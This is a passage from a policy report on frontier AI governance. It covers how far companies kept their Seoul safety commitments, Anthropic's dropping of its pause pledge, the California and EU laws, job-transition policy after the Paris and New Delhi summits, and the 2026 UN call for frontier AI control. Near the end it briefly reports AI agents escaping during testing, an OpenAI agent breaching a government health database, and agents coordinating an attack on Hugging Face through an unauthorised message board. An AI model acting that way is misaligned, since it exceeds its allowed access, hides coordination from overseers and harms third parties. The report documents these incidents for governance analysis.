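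As of December 2025, METR still listed the same six companies as "not yet." *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones.

Not all 12 policies can be credited to the summit. Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so at Seoul they promised something they were already doing. The summit's effect is easier to see at companies such as Amazon, Naver and G42, which had no such policy when they signed.

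Some published frameworks also leave out main parts of the Seoul promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the 12 frameworks. All of them described safeguards for release and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's had none of these three parts. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three, so fewer than a third of the signatories had the main parts of the promise on paper.

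METR recorded whether each element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed in more detail how much the same 12 companies had committed to, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

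The weakest parts were those an outsider would need to catch a breach. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" were usually not tied to anything measurable. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, without saying who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Plans for loss of control mostly described research still to be done, which is a serious gap given what agents did in 2026.

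Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young field, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its written policy. The researchers therefore also compared the companies with one another. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. An easy improvement to the next summit text would be to list the strongest clauses that at least one company already accepts and ask every signatory to adopt them.

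More recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a company survey collected up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scorecard gives these results:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
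|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its grades. Mistral signed and received the same grades as DeepSeek, which did not. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also received identical grades, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation, since neither company had published a framework. The grades rest on the reviewers' judgment, and each reviewer chose their own weights. The panel included the head of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Small differences between companies are therefore less meaningful than large ones.

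Companies' descriptions of their own progress also need checking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI's framework as published and substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey response. The 2026 index found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds had no practical effect.

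In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced the same lack of evidence when assessing a different set of promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023. They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. For protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

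A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence. Some companies may protect their weights well without saying how, for good security reasons. The result still matters for Seoul, whose signatories also promised to protect unreleased weights, because a developer's thresholds don't bind a thief who has a copy of its model. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it. The Seoul text includes a commitment to public transparency but sets no such deadline.

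### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks and a model for others. Its early versions defined capability levels and the protections required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic fell behind on safety.

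Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

The company had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

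Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act together. Governments instead prioritized competitiveness and growth, and safety efforts made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

A single company might not be able to provide the protections needed at the highest levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

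Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for easing its safety restrictions, in a statement reported by Firstpost. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades but does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports in certain circumstances, though the models it had in February did not yet require that. Anthropic (2026) has amended the policy three times since. One amendment clarified that the company remains free to pause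 whenever it sees fit. Another allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges, and that some companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers called this retreat a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The institute urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, said companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

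Uncertainty about a threshold does not require a company to drop the rule attached to it. Anthropic itself had applied the stricter protections in doubtful cases, and by its own account they had proved feasible. Its argument from impossibility is more serious, but the companies at Seoul addressed that situation when they promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the limit.

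It is therefore debatable whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments, and no one is responsible for settling the question. The company published its reasons, as the text requires of any signatory that changes its approach, but the clause on stopping has no exception for competition.

The argument about competitors is the strongest, because one company's pause may protect the public very little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. Google DeepMind also says in its framework that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. When it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider that similar models with few protections are already public. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding something that anyone can get elsewhere achieves little. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful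 developer sets the standard for all of them, a danger that Stelling and colleagues also point out.

OpenAI's two-week slowdown in August 2026, on terms it set itself, shows that a company can still stop alone for a short time. A halt that lasts until somebody solves a hard security problem would be much harder to sustain. For that, companies would need to pledge to stop together at a shared threshold, with the pledge taking effect once enough of them had signed. An outside body would have to decide when a model had reached the threshold, because a company can remain unsure about its own model for a long time, as Anthropic's experience with biology shows. The same body would also have to confirm that the other companies had stopped.

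### What changed when promises became law

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the index as evidence that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Part of a replacement exists in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, through its code of practice, which all build on company frameworks. Anthropic counts these laws among the successes of its original policy, since they require frontier developers to create and publish the kind of document it pioneered.

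SB 53 obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The duty to comply is the biggest change, because a developer that breaks its promises can now be fined. In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet the AI Act by signing the code of practice. The code requires them to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that they decide what counts as too dangerous before a dangerous ability appears.

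| Question | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 20 companies that chose to sign | Large frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the code's details bind those that sign it |
| To do what? | Publish a framework; stop if risks stay above the limit | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce risks; under the code, give regulators a framework that meets set criteria |
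| What triggers it? | Thresholds that each company sets | Thresholds that each company sets | Measurable tiers that each company sets |
| By when? | Framework by February 2025; no deadline for acting on a breach | A standing duty | A standing duty, with at least one tier set in advance |
| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | The state and anyone who reads the framework | The EU's AI Office |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing beyond bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of yearly sales |

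The laws fix the weakest answers in the Seoul column, those on checking and consequences, but leave the content of the limits largely to the companies. Under SB 53, a company faces a fine for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a loose one and keeping to it, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework, and the vague wording they found would make any breach harder to prove.

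Companies have begun to keep separate documents for legal compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the rule on halting development, remains in force and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the documents keeps them orderly, but it may also mean that a company's most demanding promises are in the document that regulators have the least power to enforce. Legislators could prevent that by treating every published safety policy as part of the legal framework, though companies might then publish less.

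The size of the penalty also matters. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, a $1 million fine is a small price for releasing a leading model on time. A fine of 3% of yearly sales grows with the company and would be hard to treat as a routine expense.

Europe has yet to show that it will use that power against a frontier developer. The European Commission's first major test is the case of the escaped agents. In early December 2026, it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, with formal investigations in prospect, as Stanciuc reported. Both companies had signed at Seoul, and both have frameworks that rank among the best in the comparisons. The agents escaped during testing, before any decision about release, so the case will also test how far the European rules apply inside a company's own laboratories.

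## Planning for economic transition: Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

Safety frameworks don't help people, such as bookkeepers, who lose work to a safe AI model. This kind of economic transition joined the summit agenda in Paris in February 2025 and was more prominent in New Delhi a year later. In the two summit texts, governments promised no money, benefits or taxes to deal with it. The only promise with a deadline came from AI companies, which agreed to publish statistics on how people use their systems.

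### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union supported the Paris statement, according to ANI (2025). The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments approved it as a non-binding text on 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the Paris summit's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. On work, the signatories wanted AI to benefit labour markets. They also saw a need for better shared knowledge of how AI affects jobs, to be collected by a network of observatories. This was a sensible start, but they did not say what data the observatories would gather, who would pay for them or when they would report.

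On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They asked nothing new of frontier developers, although the frameworks those developers had promised at Seoul were due that week.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American government published no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Firmer language on governance might have persuaded Britain to sign but pushed the United States further away.

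Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity on both jobs and security. He expected AI to bring possibly the largest change to the global labour market in history, and wanted governments to start measuring it.

The Carnegie Endowment describes a steady shift in the summits' focus from existential risk at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. According to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), Indian officials tried to present a broader view of what AI governance could include. Defenders of this wider agenda could point out that most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but all have workers, schools and hospitals that AI will affect. This is a good reason to add subjects to the agenda but a weaker reason to drop safety, and it would be more convincing if the new subjects had produced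 firmer promises than the old ones.

### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration attracted far more support. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the number of endorsers rose from 88 to 91 within days. The endorsers include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

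The wording helps to explain why so many governments could agree. The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "safety" or "jobs". The part on "human capital" calls for better training and AI literacy. Its endorsers "take note of" voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development, which does not commit them to using either.

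The American position had not softened. In his summit speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight and encouraged countries to build on American technology (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States could still endorse the declaration because it created no oversight.

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) criticised the declaration for setting out principles without a way to hold anyone to them, and called for measurable indicators. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event was a natural next step after Paris, where the shift from governance to commerce had begun, and that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology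 over two years, which was much more specific than anything in the declaration.

### The companies' promise to share usage data

AI companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* names eleven participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with India's BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The first seven had signed commitments at Seoul. The list includes no Chinese developer.

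PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) describes both promises. One is to test AI systems in more languages, with each company choosing the languages, tests and systems. The other is to publish statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. The companies are to remove personal details, combine the records and sort them into categories. For instance, a company might report what share of conversations were about bookkeeping and whether users wanted advice or had the model do the whole task.

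The deadline is the next summit, to be held in Geneva in 2027 according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. The companies did not agree on common categories, how often to publish or which countries to cover. One company could release a detailed dataset and another a single chart, and both could say they had kept the promise.

| Question | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration | Companies' usage-data promise |
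|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 91 countries and organisations | At least eleven companies |
| To do what about work? | Build shared knowledge through observatories | Take note of reskilling principles and a playbook | Publish statistics on how people use AI |
| What triggers it? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; it applies from the start |
| By when? | No date | No date | The Geneva summit in 2027 |
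| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Stuart Russell told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was more critical, saying that child safety, national security and loss of control had been urgent topics in the corridors but were absent from the official outcome.

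Anthropic has the clearest record of delivery. By July 2026, the company had published six editions of its Economic Index, which analyses millions of anonymised conversations with its Claude models, and had released the underlying data. It lists this work under the New Delhi commitments, although the first edition appeared in February 2025, a year before the summit. The company has also announced a $200 million fund for research on economic policy.

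*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's index to identify occupations in which people use Claude heavily. It compared how wages and employment changed in these and other occupations after 2023, using figures for 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavy-use occupations relative to the others, with no detectable effect on the number of jobs. Earlier studies mostly had to rely on guesses about which jobs AI could affect.

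The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, which is doubtful. The biggest declines were among service workers (24.3%) and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations (10.7%). Pay for the lowest-paid American workers had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of the slowdown may be a return to normal. The index also covers only one company's users. Comparable figures from the other signatories would show whether the result depends on who uses Claude.

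Nobody is responsible for collecting the companies' results or identifying those that have published none. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* urges summit organisers to evaluate progress on earlier commitments as well as announce new ones. Geneva would be a natural place to start, since the deadline falls there.

### What the job figures can and cannot show

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on American white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the researchers projected job growth from 2005 to 2019 forward, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5% of the projected total.

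White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the decline came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the broader economy.

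That last comparison is the report's best evidence that AI played a role, because a general slump should have reduced openings for beginners elsewhere too. It is not conclusive, because the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Both probably hit technology and finance, which use AI heavily, harder than most industries. The Burning Glass Institute's subtitle for the report, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is stronger than those cautions justify.

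Economists at the Canadian bank RBC thought it too early to blame AI for a lasting break in the job market. If AI were replacing many workers, those who remained should be producing much more per hour. The spread of computers and the internet raised annual productivity growth above 3%, but the latest US figure they had was 0.8%. *The Economist* went further, announcing an "AI jobs boom" in a September 2026 headline listed in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*.

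Better data would narrow the disagreement. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) says that even the American government lacks detailed, timely and impartial figures on how AI affects workers. Companies' usage statistics can show that people now use AI to draft contracts, but not whether law firms hired fewer juniors as a result. To find that out, a statistics office has to match usage with payroll and hiring records for each occupation. A stronger version of the New Delhi promise would therefore have companies report usage every quarter in the job categories that statistics offices already use, and governments publish the matching employment figures.

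### Support that starts when an indicator is crossed

Forecasts differ even more than the current evidence does. HR Dive reported a scenario from Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, in which unemployment in the information sector reaches 21.2% by 2032. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios from Anthropic for different levels of disruption.

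Governments could agree now on transition help that they would pay for only if a chosen indicator crosses a set level. This is one answer to the reasonable objection that a government shouldn't promise billions for a crisis that may never come. Governments that disagree about the forecast can still agree on the rule, since the optimists expect never to pay.

In a hypothetical country, 20% of job postings in industries that use AI heavily were open to beginners during a fixed reference period, 2021 to 2025. Support starts if this share stays at 19% or less, a relative fall of at least 5%, for two quarters in a row, and if the share in the rest of the economy has fallen by less than 1%. The second condition helps to separate an AI effect from an ordinary recession.

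The share then drops to 18.8%, which is 6% below the reference level, and stays there for two quarters while the rest of the economy holds steady. Within 60 days the government opens two schemes:

- **Wage insurance.** A worker who loses a job that paid $50,000 a year and takes one at $38,000 receives half the difference, or $6,000 a year, for two years. If 40,000 people claim it, the cost is $240 million a year and $480 million in total.
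- **A hiring grant.** Employers receive $5,000 for each beginner they take on above the previous year's number. If this leads to 30,000 hires, it costs $150 million.

The second scheme is there because of the Burning Glass finding. Wage insurance and unemployment benefit go to people who have lost a job. If AI mainly stops employers from hiring, many of the people it hurts will be graduates who have never had a job, and neither benefit will reach them.

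By June 2026, a 3% trigger would have covered all the American industries in the Burning Glass report, while a 5% trigger would have covered only some. The reference period also has to stay fixed. If it moves forward each year, a long slump gradually becomes part of the baseline and support ends while people still need it. This happened with American unemployment benefits after the 2008 recession. Extra weeks of benefit depended partly on unemployment being higher than in the previous two years, so states began to lose them when unemployment stayed high without rising further. Congress had to allow comparisons with an earlier year.

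A single indicator can also miss the damage. If Edlich and Slok are right that AI has so far reduced wage growth but not employment, a trigger based on job postings would never respond to it. A better rule would also measure wages and have an independent statistics office do the calculation, because a finance ministry that has to pay has an incentive to find no damage.

Any country could set up such a scheme alone. A summit could add a common indicator, so that other countries have warning when one suffers a shock. It could also help governments get the usage data, which a small government has little power to demand from an American company.

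### What retraining and wage insurance can achieve

Some evidence supports wage insurance. The United States ran a scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and stopped admitting new groups of workers in 2022. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. It found that those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and estimated that the scheme paid for itself. However, the scheme's success depended on other jobs being available, and a broad AI shock might make them scarcer.

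Retraining is harder to start on short notice. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that between 6 million and 16 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs, and that only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A college cannot design a nursing course, recruit teachers and graduate its first students within 60 days of a trigger, so governments would have to pay for some of that capacity before they know whether they will need it.

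Such spending is easier to justify if it would be useful anyway. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports on Rachel Lipson's proposal for policies that would help people early in their careers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, would go further and put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

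Some American trials are under way without any summit. RAISE US started with more than $500 million and is working with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It is also exploring wage insurance, among other ideas, according to Kelly Education. RAISE US's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. These partners bring money and job openings, but their involvement is also a reason for governments to evaluate the trials themselves, since AI companies benefit if voters believe that retraining will solve the problem.

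### Taxing and sharing the gains

Most governments depend heavily on taxes on wages. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, that revenue shrinks just as more people need support. FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) explains that this shift is plausible because AI requires heavy spending on data centres, chips and models, so shareholders and founders could take much of the gain. If a country responds by raising taxes on profits, companies may report those profits elsewhere.

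Governments have tried to solve that problem together before. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%, its home government can collect the missing $6 million. If the home government does not, other countries where the company operates can, so moving profits to a tax haven saves much less.

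The agreement answers the objection that tax is a national power. Each parliament still passed its own law, and no international body collects the tax. Countries agreed only on a minimum rate and on who may collect the difference when a company pays less.

But in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. That June, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the deal's two main cross-border rules. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still face minimum taxes that other countries apply to profits earned on their own territory. However, a future AI tax would also fall mostly on American companies, and the US government has shown that it can win exemptions for them from an international tax agreement that took years to negotiate.

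Poorer countries also object that most of the profits may arise far from many of the workers who lose income. According to Nolan, about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure is in the United States and China. The minimum tax does little about this, because it tends to favour the countries where companies have their headquarters or book their profits. A companion plan would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are, but it has never entered into force. *The First-Rung Problem* (2026) proposes an "AI Transition Tax" to fund a global workforce compact. The precedent suggests that such a tax would need American consent, which is unlikely at present. The New Delhi declaration offers poorer countries access to AI resources but no share of the income.

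Companies could also promise to share profits without waiting for a tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers commit in advance to give away part of extraordinarily large profits, with the amount rising as profits grow relative to world output. Suppose, again as an illustration, that world output is $120 trillion and the clause takes 20% of profits above 1% of it. A company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever made. If it made $2 trillion, it would pay 20% of the $800 billion above that threshold, or $160 billion.

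The main attraction is that companies can commit before any of them knows whether it will be the one to make such profits. Signing at that stage costs little and earns goodwill, whereas a company that had already won would have strong reason to refuse. The money could also go to any country, regardless of where the company books its profits.

A company that had signed could still avoid paying by reinvesting its income so that it reported little profit, or by moving its best technology to a firm that had not signed. Companies that have already dropped pledges to pause would be much more tempted to drop this one with $160 billion at stake, so the clause would have to be an enforceable contract that also binds successors and subsidiaries. Even then, it would pay out only after profits had become enormous, which might be years after the first workers lost income. Until then, ordinary taxes would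 have to fund their wage insurance.

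## A new international institution: the leaders' call at the UN in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asked UN members to "explore creating" an organisation that could set rules for frontier AI, help check that countries and companies follow them, and call governments together in an emergency. None of the summits before September 2026 had created such an organisation. Two months later, 32 states supported the call. The United States and China were not among the countries that launched it, and the text gives no date for starting negotiations.

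### What the leaders asked for

The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. "Mandatory" is stronger than any wording on testing from Bletchley or Seoul. But the leaders addressed this request to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. None of the leaders promised to introduce legislation that would.

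The leaders asked governments and regional organisations, such as the EU, to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also called for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". That matters to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which cannot afford a testing institute like Britain's. The leaders did not define a serious incident. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers presumably counts, but one that tries and fails might not.

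The request to UN members is the most ambitious. In the text that the President of Finland published, the new institution should be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". An institution can write standards with a small staff and no special access. Verification, however, requires an agreement whose compliance can be checked, and "enable" leaves open whether the institution would send its own inspectors or only train other people's. Convening states is useful only if somebody at the meeting can act.

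Governments also never produced the shared thresholds they had aimed for at Seoul. Until someone does, an institution with the power to convene states would have no agreed basis for deciding when to do so.

### Who signed, and when

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, recruited some of the signatories by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes that his country would join. This informal recruiting may help explain why the call came together so quickly and why it settles so little.

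Counts of the signatories differ because the list stayed open and because people counted different things. At the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries, which looks like a count of the names. The figure of 32 states comes from UN News in late November.

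The first signatories included Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so support reached well beyond the Western leaders who started the effort. However, as Stanciuc noted, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has its headquarters in a country that signed at the launch. Whatever rules the signatories agreed on, they would have no authority over the laboratories where the most capable models are trained.

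They do have other kinds of influence. The EU can regulate any model sold in Europe, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Using either to force American companies into an international scheme would start a serious trade dispute, and nobody who signed has suggested it.

Britain did not join the September call, but it did not reject the idea. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer work between their AI institutes on testing and to make international governance more compatible. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not mention the September call and creates no legal obligations.

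### What company heads told the Security Council

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (de Mooij, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

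Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share newly found weaknesses. He also said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

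Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models for themselves. The bioweapons ban should be the easiest part to agree on, because most countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. But that treaty, in force since 1975, has never had an inspection system, so a similar promise about AI would have the same main weakness.

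Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council as a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted much more. He argued in his speech (Bengio, 2026) that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release. They would also need liability insurance and a licence, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, rejecting the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice.

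Bengio has a point, since OpenAI did slow down briefly that August, but he also told the Council not to count on companies to do so. He and the executives agreed that outside rules were needed. The executives may have mixed motives, because a company that already has a large safety team can meet a strict testing standard more cheaply than a small rival. That is a reason to let someone other than the executives write the standard, but it does not make a standard unnecessary.

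Governments disagreed about who should write the rules for AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that the task could not be left to them, and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI with nuclear technology, which countries also had to regulate together. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any international scheme.

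The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a technological clique and making others take sides. He also promoted open-source models, which are China's usual approach. A standards body inside the UN might address his concern about cliques, but open-source models would be harder to reconcile with what the leaders want, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report from the Xinhua news agency.

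The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution. Given such firm American opposition, the Council is a poor place to create an institution, though it is a good place to raise the alarm.

### What the UN already has

The leaders asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms. These include the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI.

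The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They assess published research and write an annual report that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is separate from the *International AI Safety Report* that came out of the Bletchley summit, although Bengio has a leading role in both.

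The panel has worked quickly so far. It presented its first assessment in July 2026 and published a brief on AI agents on 21 September, as the General Assembly opened. According to Aguirre, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". De Mooij reports that the brief describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their July attack on Hugging Face. Two months is a very short time to assess such an incident. But the panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so it depends on what developers and independent researchers reveal.

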